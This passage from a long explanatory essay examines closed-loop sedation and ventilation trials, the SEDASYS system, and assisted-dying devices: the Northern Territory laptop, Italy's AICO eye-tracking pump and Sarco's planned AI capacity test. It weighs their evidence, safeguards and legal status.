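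| Minute | Depth if a dose works within one minute | Depth if a dose takes three minutes | Dose given in the three-minute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 0 |

With the fast drug, depth approaches 10 and never passes it. With the slow drug, the reading stays at 0 for the first two minutes, so the controller repeats the full dose twice. At minute 4 the reading is exactly on target and the controller stops dosing, but 7.5 units already in the patient have yet to act, and the pump cannot remove them.

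An integral term would make this worse, because the error accumulates before the drug takes effect. A derivative term with a gain of 0.5 would cancel the dose at minute 3 and lower the peak to 15, but it could not prevent the first three doses, since the reading is not changing when the pump gives them. Reducing $K_p$ to 0.1 would remove the overshoot, but depth would be only 3.9 at minute 6, which is a long wait for someone in severe distress.

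Designers can improve the controller by giving it a model of how the drug moves through the body, so that it accounts for doses that have not yet taken effect. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues, 2018) compared methods of this kind in a pilot study of patients sedated after surgery. However, a model fitted to surgical patients may predict poorly for someone whose liver and kidneys are failing.

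### Trials of closed-loop anaesthesia

These systems usually measure sedation depth with the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 based on brain waves. Lower scores mean deeper sedation. According to *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, values of 70 to 90 correspond to moderate sedation and 40 to 59 to general anaesthesia.

In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three medical centres to closed-loop or open-loop control of propofol. Closed-loop control did better on the main outcome, a score for the accuracy and steadiness of control.

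Results were similar in children. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* compared automatic control in 59 children aged one to six with manual control by anaesthetists in 60. Both groups aimed for a bispectral index (BIS) of 50. The automatic system kept the BIS between 40 and 60 for more of the time, and the children spent less time too lightly anaesthetised. It also changed the infusion more often than the anaesthetists did.

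Both trials judged the controller mainly by how well it kept the number it was controlling in range. This is a reasonable engineering test, and there are good reasons to want that number in range during surgery, but the grimacing man's pump would also have passed. The evidence is also thinner outside the operating theatre. The study by Neckebroek and colleagues, for instance, was a small observational study in intensive care.

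### SEDASYS

One automated sedation system reached hospitals. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built SEDASYS so that a doctor and nurse without training in general anaesthesia could sedate patients for colonoscopy or upper-gut endoscopy. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes in detail how the machine and clinicians divided the work.

A clinician entered an infusion rate. SEDASYS calculated a starting dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued the infusion at the entered rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. To test responsiveness, it played a sound or vibrated a handset, and the patient had to squeeze the handset.

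SEDASYS could reduce sedation by itself but could not raise the maintenance rate. When oxygen or breathing began to fall, it suspended the infusion and resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far, it stopped the infusion until a clinician restarted it by hand. It also increased oxygen flow automatically. Low blood pressure triggered an alarm but did not change the dose, because giving less sedative is not always the right response.

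Only clinicians could decide to deepen sedation. They could raise the infusion rate once every three minutes at most, a limit that guards against the kind of overshoot in the table above. They could also press a button for a brief extra dose, and did so in 77% of colonoscopies in the main trial. The machine blocked an extra dose only during the 90 seconds after the previous one. If the patient had stopped breathing, it warned the clinician but still delivered the dose on request. SEDASYS was therefore only partly closed-loop, since it could reduce sedation automatically when it detected danger but could not adjust the dose to reach a target depth.

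The main trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to SEDASYS or to the usual sedation given by a nurse. Its primary outcome combined how far and for how long blood oxygen saturation fell below 90%, so lower scores were better. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with the usual sedation. The difference for upper endoscopy was smaller (38.6 against 60.2) and could have been due to chance. SEDASYS patients also woke sooner, after about three minutes instead of six or seven. But 12 of the 496 SEDASYS patients became more deeply sedated than intended at least once, compared with 5 of the 504 patients sedated by nurses.

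Those episodes of deep sedation delayed approval. The FDA's advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to recommend approval with conditions, but the agency refused the following year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013, after the company added a training programme and accepted restrictions. Patients had to be adults who were healthy or only mildly ill. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available, and the team member managing sedation could not take part in the endoscopy.

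Ethicon stopped selling the system in March 2016. The company said it was shifting investment to products with better prospects and denied that safety was a reason (Gapinski, 2016). SEDASYS cost $150 to $200 per case, far less than an anaesthesia professional, but US insurers paid for it out of the fixed fee for the endoscopy, whereas the professional could bill separately. A clinic could therefore lose money by using the machine. The restrictions also excluded many patients. A former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists told Gapinski that nobody was sure whether "on call" meant in the room or somewhere in the building.

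Ethicon had also recalled SEDASYS in May 2015, in the FDA's most serious recall class. According to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* (2015), an entry in a journalists' database, disinfectants not specified in the manufacturer's instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic. The fault was in the housing, not the dosing software, so it does not contradict the company's account. One hospital had used SEDASYS in more than 8,000 procedures and regretted losing it.

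### Ventilators that adjust themselves

Automated ventilation has a larger body of evidence. A typical system is INTELLiVENT-ASV. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* explains that it has target ranges for the carbon dioxide in exhaled air and the oxygen in the blood. With each breath, the ventilator adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the pressure that holds the lungs open and the concentration of oxygen.

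Researchers have tested such systems mostly for weaning, the gradual reduction of support until a recovering patient can breathe alone. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 randomized trials with 5,052 participants. Automated systems shortened ventilation by about 24% and reduced the chance that staff would have to reinsert the breathing tube, but made little or no difference to deaths. The size of the benefit varied widely between trials, and none of them measured patients' quality of life.

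A large trial published after that review found no such gain. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with staff following a written protocol at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Patients entered the trial within an hour of starting ventilation. Among the 1,201 patients analysed, the median number of days alive and off the ventilator in the first four weeks was 16.7 with the automated system and 16.3 with the protocol, a difference that chance could easily explain. The automated system kept breathing closer to recommended settings. Dangerously low oxygen and high carbon dioxide were rarer with it, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

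The trials' results most likely conflict because their comparison groups received different standards of care. NEJM Clinician notes that most of the earlier trials were small or took place in units where practice varied. An automated system constantly checks whether each patient is ready to breathe alone, so it should help most where staff check irregularly. In the new trial, both groups followed the same weaning and sedation protocols, which left less for the machine to improve. If this explanation is right, a hospital could get much of the benefit from a good protocol and enough nurses to follow it.

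None of these trials tested ventilator withdrawal, which staff sometimes call by the misleading name "terminal weaning". In ordinary weaning, the machine lowers support when the patient copes and raises it again when the patient does not. During a withdrawal, staff lower support knowing that the patient may be unable to breathe without it. A standard closed-loop ventilator would undo the withdrawal by restoring support when the patient's breathing fails.

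### Comfort as a target

The safeguards in SEDASYS would cause a similar problem in palliative sedation. The machine stopped the sedative when breathing stopped, and it limited dose increases based on the patient's responses to the handset. These rules make sense for a healthy adult having a colonoscopy, but a dying patient's breathing often becomes slow and irregular, with long pauses, regardless of sedation. A pump with these rules could stop the drug during a pause and let the patient wake in distress.

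A controller that targeted a brain-wave reading instead of breathing would avoid that error, but the reading can stay in range while the patient is in distress, as in the hypothetical case. The controller could also sedate the patient too deeply. If set to hold a BIS of 50, it would keep the patient at the depth of general anaesthesia even if light sedation had already brought relief.

The BIS value itself is not fully reliable either. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that movement and certain drugs can distort it, and advises clinicians to follow its trend and check the patient's responses instead of trusting a single reading. Patients near the end of life are often restless and receiving several drugs, which makes them poor candidates for automatic sedation control based on BIS.

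Research on BIS in palliative care is at an early stage. *Do palliative care patients and relatives think it would be acceptable* describes the subject as under-researched and, in preparation for a trial, reports what 25 people recruited through a UK hospice, including ten patients and eleven bereaved relatives, thought of the technology. Six, Laureys and colleagues (2018), in *Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)*, set out a plan to compare objective measurements with people's judgements of how comfortable sedated patients were. They were concerned that caregivers have to rely on observation, when neuroscience has sometimes found consciousness and pain that observers had missed. This is a good reason to use a monitor alongside the nurse's observations, but not to let the monitor set the dose.

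For now, staff mostly use observation scales to assess sedation. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation* found that most studies used the Ramsay Sedation Scale or the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, which runs from +4 for a combative patient to −5 for one who cannot be roused. Researchers have adapted the Richmond scale for palliative care but have not validated the Ramsay scale there. The Richmond scale measures sedation and agitation, so a quiet patient in pain could score well on it.

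Distress is common when staff withdraw a ventilator. Fehnel, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Withdrawal of Mechanical Ventilation in the Intensive Care Unit*, followed 153 patients in 12 US intensive care units until death or for up to three hours. Of these, 91% had at least one episode of distress, usually laboured breathing. In a French analysis of 450 patients, published in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2020, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2020), Robert, Le Gouge and Reignier found distress in 50%, but they counted different signs, such as gasps and blocked airways.

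Fehnel and colleagues also found more episodes among patients with lower levels of consciousness. This does not prove greater suffering, because observers cannot tell how much an unconscious patient feels, but it does make a low brain-wave reading weak evidence of comfort. Patients given pain-relieving medication in the hour before withdrawal had about a quarter fewer episodes. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Still, the finding points to a limit of feedback control. A PID controller acts only after an error appears, whereas a nurse who knows that the ventilator is about to come off can treat the patient before distress starts.

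### A withdrawal algorithm for nurses

The closest thing to automated end-of-life care that researchers have tested is a set of rules that nurses carry out. Margaret Campbell developed the Respiratory Distress Observation Scale (RDOS) for patients who cannot report breathlessness. According to *Impact of a 12‐Element Nurse‐Led Tracheostomy Care Bundle on Stoma Integrity*, an observer scores each of eight signs from 0 to 2, for a total of 0 to 16: heart rate, breathing rate, restlessness, use of the neck and shoulder muscles to breathe, abdomen and chest moving in opposite directions, grunting, flared nostrils and a fearful expression.

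Campbell's trial used the scale to guide ventilator withdrawal. The investigators reasoned, in Veeva's *An algorithmic approach to ventilator withdrawal at the end of life*, that too little medication leaves the patient in distress, too much may hasten death, and nobody knew the effective doses. In engineering terms, the right gain was unknown, so the nurse had to find it for each patient by giving medication and scoring the response.

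The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all intensive care units begin with usual care and switch to the new method one after another in random order. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2017), the nurse first establishes whether the patient is conscious, tests for swelling around the breathing tube, and considers medication in advance. The nurse then chooses a method of withdrawal, scores and treats distress, and decides whether to remove the tube. The remaining steps are deciding on continuous medication and oxygen and checking for the harsh breathing that a narrowed airway causes.

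Physician's Weekly summarised results from 2022 that appear to come from this trial, covering 120 patients under usual care and 48 under the algorithm. Staff turned the ventilator off in one step for all usual-care patients, but reduced support gradually for 58% of the algorithm group, over 18 minutes on average. The algorithm group as a whole had lower distress scores when the ventilator was turned off and 15 minutes later, and the difference at 30 minutes was borderline. The usual-care group received more pain-relieving and sedative medication, which surprised the researchers because more medication might be expected to reduce distress. They suggested that staff who measure distress may need less medication to treat it.

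That explanation is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it. The algorithm changed both the speed of withdrawal and the medication, and either could have reduced distress. Staff knew which method they were using. Nurses also adjusted treatment using the same scale that researchers used to measure the outcome, a weakness shared by the closed-loop anaesthesia trials. The trial excluded patients who were conscious and mentally intact, so it provides no evidence about people who could have described their own breathlessness.

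Doctors still disagree about how quickly to withdraw ventilation. *Palliative extubation in intensive care units* found no evidence that either gradually reducing ventilation or immediately removing the tube is better overall, although immediate removal carries a higher risk of respiratory distress. A machine that always used one method would do so without evidence that the method is better overall.

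### Which steps a machine could take

Campbell's algorithm is a useful test of automation because it divides withdrawal into separate tasks. The trial involved no automatic control, so the assessment below is an inference from those tasks and from what existing machines can do.

| Step | What a machine could do | What needs bedside judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Assess consciousness | Supply a brain-wave reading | Whether the patient responds to voice or touch |
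| Medicate in advance | Prompt the nurse | How likely distress is and what the patient would want |
| Choose the method | Show recent breathing patterns | Gradual or immediate withdrawal |
| Reduce ventilator support | Lower it in preset steps and pause if distress rises | When to begin and whether to continue |
| Score distress | Measure heart and breathing rates, and perhaps detect movement and sounds | What is causing the signs |
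| Adjust medication | Change the rate within set limits | The limits, and whether medication is the right treatment |
| Remove the tube | Nothing at present | Timing, airway problems and the family's readiness |

Reducing ventilator support is technically the easiest step to automate, because the ventilator already controls it. The ventilator would also have to detect distress so that it could pause the reduction, but standard monitors measure only two of the eight signs on Campbell's scale, heart rate and breathing rate. These contribute at most 4 of the 16 points. Fehnel and colleagues counted a score above 3 as distress, so an observer could score a patient well above that threshold while a machine with only those two measurements gave a score of zero. Cameras and microphones might detect some of the other signs, but tape and tubing cover part of the face, and a fearful expression is hard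 to define for software.

Brain activity related to breathing might eventually provide a better signal than BIS. *Opioid-associated modulation of respiratory-related cortical activity in dyspnoeic mechanically ventilated patients* describes recording this activity in patients who were breathless on a ventilator, then giving them medication to relieve the breathlessness. A signal that tracked breathlessness would be much closer to the right target, though it would still miss pain, fear and a full bladder.

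Finding the cause of distress comes before adjusting medication, even though the adjustment looks like a natural task for a closed loop. A patient may be restless because of pain, secretions in the throat or an uncomfortable position, and more sedative would hide these problems without treating them. A nurse can clear the throat or turn the patient, then see whether the restlessness passes. The controller would also need a safe fallback mode in case a sensor slips off, which is likely when a patient is restless.

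None of these closed-loop trials tested a system for end-of-life care, and the approval of SEDASYS did not cover it. Someone may have tried one unnoticed, but a hospital that used automatic control for a dying patient would be using the machine outside the conditions in which researchers had shown it to work.

A simpler system that could be useful sooner would estimate distress continuously and alert the nurse when the estimate rose, and the nurse would still decide the dose. It would help only if it did not add so many false alarms that staff stopped responding. Even this system depends on practices that some hospitals lack. *Intensive End-of-Life Care* describes a Canadian centre whose practice differed from a 2016 national guideline that recommended validated symptom scales, clear rules for adjusting medication and stepwise ventilator withdrawal. The centre responded with a standard set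 of written orders, which gives nurses a score to act on and needs no new machine. Using the orders would also produce the records of scores, doses and responses that engineers would need before they could design a controller for dying patients.

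## Authorising a machine to begin

An assisted-dying infusion may reach its point of no return soon after it starts, so the most important checks have to come first.

Someone has to establish that the patient is legally eligible and has the mental capacity to decide. Someone, or something, has to establish that the patient wants to go ahead now and is acting freely. Someone also has to establish that the device works, meaning that it starts when the patient tells it to and stays off otherwise. A confused patient can press a button, and so can a patient who is giving in to a relative, so a single press can be mistaken for proof that these conditions are met.

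These findings also go out of date at different speeds. An incurable illness usually stays incurable, but a patient can lose capacity overnight because of an infection, or change their mind in seconds. An eye tracker may need recalibrating after someone moves the screen.

In most end-of-life procedures, people do all of this checking. A patient on a ventilator is often unconscious, so staff rely on the patient's earlier refusals or on whoever may lawfully decide for them. A clinician then operates the machine. In assisted dying, designers have given part of the checking to software.

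### A laptop that asked three questions

The earliest well-known example comes from Australia's Northern Territory, where the Rights of the Terminally Ill Act took effect in July 1996. It allowed a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill adult who asked for it. Philip Nitschke, a doctor who had campaigned for the law, connected a laptop to a machine that gave the injection. The laptop displayed three questions in turn, and the patient had to answer yes to each. The questions established that the patient knew continuing would cause death, and the last screen displayed a warning that the injection would follow in 15 seconds. Four people died this way before Australia's federal parliament overturned the Act in March 1997.

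A doctor could legally have given the injection without a computer, but Nitschke wanted patients to perform the final act themselves. The laptop guarded against starting the injection by accident or without knowing what it would do. It could not detect depression or pressure from relatives. The Act left eligibility to doctors, including a psychiatrist who had to confirm that the patient did not have treatable depression.

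*Seven deaths in Darwin* (1998), by David Kissane, Annette Street and Nitschke, describes seven patients who had sought to use the Act. Symptoms of depression were common, and doctors sometimes disagreed about whether an illness was terminal. The laptop could not have settled either matter. But some patients who had met every condition postponed their deaths. A last question was useful for them because their earlier approval did not show that they wanted to die that day.

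### AICO and the "Libera" case

Italy's eye-controlled device exists because people who choose assisted suicide there must administer the substance themselves. In 2019 the Constitutional Court allowed assisted suicide for people who can make their own decisions, have an irreversible illness that causes them intolerable suffering, and depend on life-sustaining treatment. Il Post's *Il capo del CNR sta ostacolando la legge sul suicidio assistito* (2026) explains that self-administration separates assisted suicide from euthanasia, which Italy bans. A doctor who administered the substance would commit the crime of killing a consenting person, under Article 579 of the criminal code.

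This rule excluded anyone who could not move. "Libera", a pseudonym, was a 55-year-old Tuscan woman with multiple sclerosis who could not press the button on the usual pump. According to Avvenire's *In Toscana il primo suicidio assistito con comando oculare* (2026), she asked a Florence court to let her doctor administer the substance. The judge referred Article 579 to the Constitutional Court, which left the offence in force and called for a search in Italy and abroad for a device she could operate.

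No suitable device was on the market. The Tribunale di Firenze (2026) recounts in its order of 17 March 2026 that private companies declined to develop one and the health authority had no power to make them. The court therefore appointed Italy's National Research Council (CNR) as its technical assistant and asked it to adapt existing equipment so that the patient's will would become "a free, conscious and unequivocal act". CNR's device is now known as AICO, and its full Italian name means roughly "integrated system for controlled self-administration by eye tracking".

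AICO connects eye-tracking software to an infusion pump. After health staff prepare the line into the vein, the patient has to complete a sequence of confirmations by eye, and the software starts the pump automatically after the last one. The order does not specify the number or wording of the confirmations. Fanpage's *Come funziona il dispositivo a comando oculare del CNR* noted when Libera died that no technical sheet or manual was publicly available, which left outside specialists little to examine.

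CNR tested the system with saline at Libera's home on 27 February 2026, in the presence of her doctor, her lawyers and representatives of the health authority. The technicians ran it once without connecting it to a vein, to see whether it recognised the eye movements and whether the start command reached the pump. They then ran it with the line in a vein, to match actual use as closely as possible. They found no technical problems in either run.

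Testing at home made sense, because an eye tracker that works in a laboratory may not work with a particular patient's posture, eyes and lighting. But two runs show little about reliability, since a system that failed at random in one use out of ten would still pass both 81% of the time ($0.9^2$). The court took some reassurance from CNR's use of recognised medical devices as a starting point, which is good evidence about the pump but much weaker evidence about the new software that controls it. The test aims that the court lists all concern whether the system would start and run properly. They do not include trying to make it start by mistake, for instance by having Libera look around the screen without meaning to confirm anything.

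The court left it to Libera's chosen doctor to judge whether the device suited her clinical condition and whether it was safe to proceed. It ordered the health authority to give the equipment and the substance to that doctor, who would assist her if and when she decided to go ahead. The doctor could therefore refuse to proceed but could not lawfully start the pump for her.

The order did not require a new assessment of Libera's capacity on the day she used the device. Controradio's *Fine Vita* reports that the health authority had confirmed her eligibility with an opinion from an ethics committee. The court dates the medical commission's decision to 13 September 2024, although Avvenire puts the approval in July of that year. Either way, more than 18 months passed before she used the device. A conscientious doctor would talk to her first and treat confusion as a reason to stop, but a written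 requirement would be safer.

The confirmations protect only a patient who has doubts before the last confirmation. The order mentions that the procedure can be stopped before final activation, but not whether Libera or her doctor could have stopped the pump once it was running.

Libera died at home on 25 March 2026 after starting the infusion herself.

### What a sequence of confirmations can establish

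An eye-controlled device needs confirmations more than a push-button device does. People also use their eyes to see, so a system that treats every look as a command will act on looks the user didn't intend as commands. The computer scientist Robert Jacob named this the Midas touch problem in 1990. A common remedy is to make the user hold their gaze on a target for a set time. For a dangerous command, designers can also require several selections in a row.

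Suppose a stray look sets off any one confirmation with probability $p$, and the tracker misses a deliberate look with probability $q$. If the errors are independent, the chance that stray looks set off $k$ confirmations in a row is $p^k$, and the chance that a willing patient completes the sequence on the first attempt is $(1-q)^k$. The table uses an invented value of 5% for both $p$ and $q$.

| Confirmations | Chance of an accidental start | Chance that a willing patient succeeds at the first attempt |
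|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 86% |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 81% |

Each extra confirmation makes an accident 20 times less likely and lowers a willing patient's chance of success by about five percentage points. The added safety is usually worth this reduction because the patient can try again, but someone whose eyes tire quickly may not manage a long sequence several times.

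Repeated confirmations protect the patient less if the errors are not independent. A badly calibrated eye tracker may place every look on the "yes" area, so that four confirmations are little better than one. Moving "yes" to a different place on each screen would help. People who have already agreed three times may also agree a fourth time out of habit, as they do with warnings on a computer.

Avvenire's *Fine vita, per “Libera” usato il dispositivo del Cnr* (2026) reported that Emilio Campana, the engineer who built AICO with a colleague at CNR, told the Italian Senate that the device does not replace the patient's will but allows the patient to express it and carry it out. He is right that the command comes from the patient, but the software determines which eye movements count as a command, and the patient has to trust its designers on that.

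Even a perfect sequence would satisfy only part of the court's request for a free, conscious and unequivocal act. It can make the act unequivocal, and clear wording can remind patients what will happen. But it cannot show whether a patient is acting freely, because a patient under pressure from relatives would make the same eye movements. Someone therefore has to speak to the patient alone beforehand.

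### Why the Health Ministry did not class AICO as a medical device

While building AICO, CNR asked Italy's Health Ministry whether the system needed authorisation under the EU's medical device regulation. In an opinion quoted by the Florence court, the Ministry accepted that AICO looks like a medical device, since its software changes how a CE-marked pump starts (the mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the pump meets EU requirements). But the regulation defines a medical device by its developer's intended purpose, which must be medical, such as diagnosing or treating a disease or compensating for a disability. The Ministry held that AICO's purpose was not medical. For the same reason, it ruled out the special exemptions that allow unapproved devices to be used in the interest of public health or patients' health and safety.

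Eye control arguably does compensate for a disability, because it lets a paralysed person operate a pump. The Ministry evidently judged the system by its final purpose, the patient's death, rather than by what the eye tracker contributes. That reading of the regulation is defensible, but it has the odd result that an ordinary syringe pump must meet safety requirements that do not apply to AICO as a whole, even though an error by AICO could be far worse.

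The Ministry partly dealt with this by recommending functional tests at an accredited laboratory, whatever the device's legal status.

The court ruled without waiting for those tests. Lawyers for the state had confirmed that the recommendation was not binding. The judge reasoned that outside testing would take too long, because the Constitutional Court had recognised Libera's right to use means available within a time reasonably related to her suffering. The judge also relied on the successful test at her home, the health authority's participation in the checks and CNR's official role in testing and certification. The decision applied only to her case and set no standard for later ones.

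Urgency was a good reason to proceed, since Libera had already waited two years. CNR's official role was a weaker reason, because CNR had built the device and could not independently review its own work, however competent it was. The court's reasoning would be hard to extend to a device meant for many patients, because a hidden fault could affect all of them.

The classification later caused confusion in parliament. In May 2026, senators working on an assisted-dying bill asked CNR's president, Andrea Lenzi, whether a suitable device existed for people who are completely paralysed. Il Post reports that Lenzi said no device that complied with European rules was available, and that he knew of no studies or trials aimed at building one. Il Post calls this answer false because CNR had built AICO only months earlier. According to Il Riformista's *Fine vita, caos al Senato nell'audizione per il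 Ddl*, Italy's National Institute of Health maintained that no *medical device* existed specifically for this purpose. That was correct on the Ministry's reading of the regulation, but it could easily suggest that no device existed at all.

NT+ Diritto's *Fine vita, scontro sul dispositivo Cnr usato da Libera* reports that Campana testified that AICO was made to measure for one person and was neither a medical device nor a commercial product. He added that CNR had told the Florence court early on that it could quickly make identical copies for the most common types of disability. The health authority paid about €10,000 for the prototype. If parliament passed a law that accepted only approved medical devices, patients like Libera could meet every other condition and still have no lawful way to proceed.

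### Lending the device to other patients

A second patient soon became a candidate for a device built for one person. "Irene", also an invented name, is a 72-year-old woman from the Naples area with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. She breathes with a ventilator and communicates through an eye pointer. In October 2025, her health authority confirmed that she met all the requirements. That month, Torresette's *Due suicidi medicalmente assistiti* (2025) described how the authority had handled two requests for medically assisted suicide. A permanent commission of specialists visited each patient at home and reported to a regional ethics committee, which gave its opinion.

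Irene then had approval but no device. La Verità's *Le Regioni si aiutano a far morire i malati*, an opinion piece hostile to assisted dying, quotes the Naples authority as saying that two market consultations attracted no interest and that a request to CNR for a second device also failed. The Tuscan health authority had AICO but wanted a new test before lending it, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Malata di Sla ha il via libera per il suicidio assistito* (2026). Filomena Gallo, who is Irene's lawyer and leads the Luca Coscioni Association, which campaigns for assisted dying, replied that staff needed only to move the equipment and calibrate the pointer for Irene. The delay was risky because Irene had a worsening eye problem, and Ottopagine's *Prigioniera della SLA e della burocrazia* reported that she might lose the ability to use the pointer.

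A laboratory needs to repeat its tests of the hardware and software only if someone changes the equipment, but the system needs calibrating for each patient because eyes, posture and medication vary. A sensible rule would require one independent test of the system and then a trial run with each patient, which staff could repeat if the patient's eyesight or condition changed.

In August 2026 a court in Torre Annunziata, near Naples, ordered the transfer. TGCom24's *Fine vita, accolto il ricorso per suicidio assistito di una donna* (2026) reports that Irene had confirmed her wishes to the judge remotely, using her eye pointer. The device reached her home, she tried it on 14 September, and she decided to wait. InterNapoli's *Fine vita, l'Asl dovrà garantire lo strumento per il suicidio assistito* quotes her telling the court that she had managed the procedure easily, which reassured her, and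 that she wanted more time with her husband and daughter. She also wanted to choose the date freely, rather than because she might later be unable to use the machine.

The court responded on 9 October by ordering a copy of the system for the Naples authority. It also guaranteed that the Tuscan device would be available again in January if the copy was not ready. This protected Irene's freedom to decide as well as her access to the device. A patient who has to return borrowed equipment by a certain date may choose to die earlier than they otherwise would. A confirmation screen would not reveal the deadline's influence, because the patient would truthfully answer yes.

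Irene uses eye tracking to talk to doctors, to address a judge and, if she goes ahead, to start the pump. A tracking error in a typed sentence usually shows up as a spelling mistake, but an accidental "yes" looks the same as a deliberate one. Before the confirmations begin, staff could ask her to write in her own words what she wants to happen, which would be much harder to produce by accident.

In December 2026 the Tuscan health authority announced that AICO had undergone the independent test the Ministry had recommended. TG Toscana's *Suicidio assistito* (2026) reports that an accredited laboratory certified the device at a company's premises in Calenzano, near Florence. The authority then registered the device as its own. The authority describes AICO as the only device in Italy for people who cannot move, and says that health authorities can now use it without going to court if the patient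 meets the Constitutional Court's conditions.

The authority also says that a health authority in another region has already borrowed AICO without involving a judge. NoiTV's *Fine vita anche per le persone immobilizzate* (2026) adds that the device was used after certification in a case in Campania, the region around Naples, but does not identify the patient. The claim that no judge was involved seems to conflict with the August court order for a transfer to the same region. There may have been another loan, or the authority may mean only that it needed no further order. Qui News Pisa's *Suicidio assistito, certificato il dispositivo AIC* (2026) slightly supports the second reading, since it says there was no "new" judicial intervention.

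Laboratory certification does not make AICO a medical device, because the Ministry based its opinion on what the device is for, not how well it works. Toscana Media News' *Fine vita, via libera al nuovo macchinario* (2026) nevertheless calls it an officially certified medical device.

The administrative route should spare patients months of litigation, but judges had also done some of the checking. The judge in Florence examined the test results with all the parties, and the judge in Torre Annunziata heard directly from the patient. A laboratory certificate replaces only the review of the equipment, so the health authority still needs someone outside the treating team to hear from the patient shortly before the device is used.

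### Sarco and the automated capacity test

Nitschke, who built the Northern Territory machine, now proposes to automate the assessment of capacity as well. A person activates his Sarco capsule by pressing a button inside it. Thubron reports in *The Swiss suicide pod now uses AI to decide who can end* that users of a new version for couples would take an online test with an avatar instead of seeing a psychiatrist. Passing would switch on the capsule's power for 24 hours. Anyone who had not pressed the button by then would have to take the test again.

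Thubron's article describes a plan, although its headline suggests that this is already happening. Nitschke said that the test was not working when the Sarco capsule was first used, in Switzerland in September 2024. A Dutch psychiatrist assessed the 64-year-old American woman who died. Thubron describes this as the capsule's only use.

| Check | Northern Territory laptop | AICO in Libera's case | Sarco as planned |
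|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and capacity | Doctors, including a psychiatrist | Medical commission and ethics committee | AI test of capacity |
| Current, voluntary decision | Three questions on a screen | Eye confirmations, with her chosen doctor assisting | A button, pressed within 24 hours of passing |
| Working device | Nitschke, who built it | CNR's tests at her home, with a laboratory test only after her death | Not part of the AI test |

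The capsule responds only to a button, but the capacity test would be highly autonomous. It would make a medical decision without a doctor's supervision, which even level 4 of the surgical scale requires, and that decision would directly unlock the capsule.

The 24-hour limit would keep the capacity assessment much closer to the death than in Libera's case. But delirium can develop within hours, and an online test cannot easily establish who else is in the room or whether someone is coaching the user. These problems are worse for a couple, because one partner may be going along with the other. A psychiatrist would normally check for this by interviewing each partner alone.

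Nitschke defends the plan by arguing that psychiatrists disagree about capacity, so a patient's access depends on which psychiatrist they see. Research gives this some support. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Daniel Marson and colleagues had five doctors judge the same patients' capacity to consent to treatment. The doctors agreed in only 56% of judgements about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, with a kappa of 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Attitudes of Oregon psychiatrists toward physician-assisted suicide* (1996), Linda Ganzini and colleagues found that only 6% of the Oregon psychiatrists they surveyed were very confident that a single evaluation would show whether a mental disorder was impairing a patient's judgement.

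But the Oregon survey also counts against Sarco, because if one meeting with a psychiatrist is not enough, a single online test is unlikely to be better. Doctors also need not disagree as much as Marson and colleagues found. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (2005), Ruth Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers separately assess the same patients using a structured interview, and their kappa was 0.82. Those patients were deciding about treatment, not assisted dying, so the figure may not carry over. Still, it suggests that a standard set of questions can remove much of the inconsistency while clinicians continue to make the assessments.

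Critics of the AI test point to errors. Thubron notes that chatbots can get things very wrong, especially in health matters. Software might well be more consistent than psychiatrists, but it can also be consistently wrong. Its error rate is also hard to measure when the experts whose judgements would set the standard disagree with one another.

How well software can assess capacity depends on which part of capacity it is testing. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso's widely used account divides capacity into understanding the relevant facts, appreciating how they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice. An avatar could probably test whether someone understands that pressing the button will cause death. Appreciation is harder to test, because a severely depressed person may describe a treatment and its success rate accurately while being convinced that it could never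 help them. A psychiatrist can explore that conviction over several meetings, speak to the family and see whether it changes as the depression is treated.

No published study appears to have shown that an AI system can reliably judge a person's capacity to choose assisted dying. A convincing study would compare the software with a panel of clinicians who had assessed each person independently. It would have to include people with depression or early dementia, and people who had been coached. The most important result would be how often the software passed people the panel had judged to lack capacity, because in Sarco's design nobody would review the software's decision before the capsule unlocked.

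Software could be useful sooner in a smaller role. It could give every patient the same questions, record the answers and flag contradictions for a psychiatrist, who would then interview the patient and decide. This would reduce the inconsistency that Nitschke complains about, and the psychiatrist could still explain why they had approved or refused the patient.

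## Supervision and handover between staff and machine

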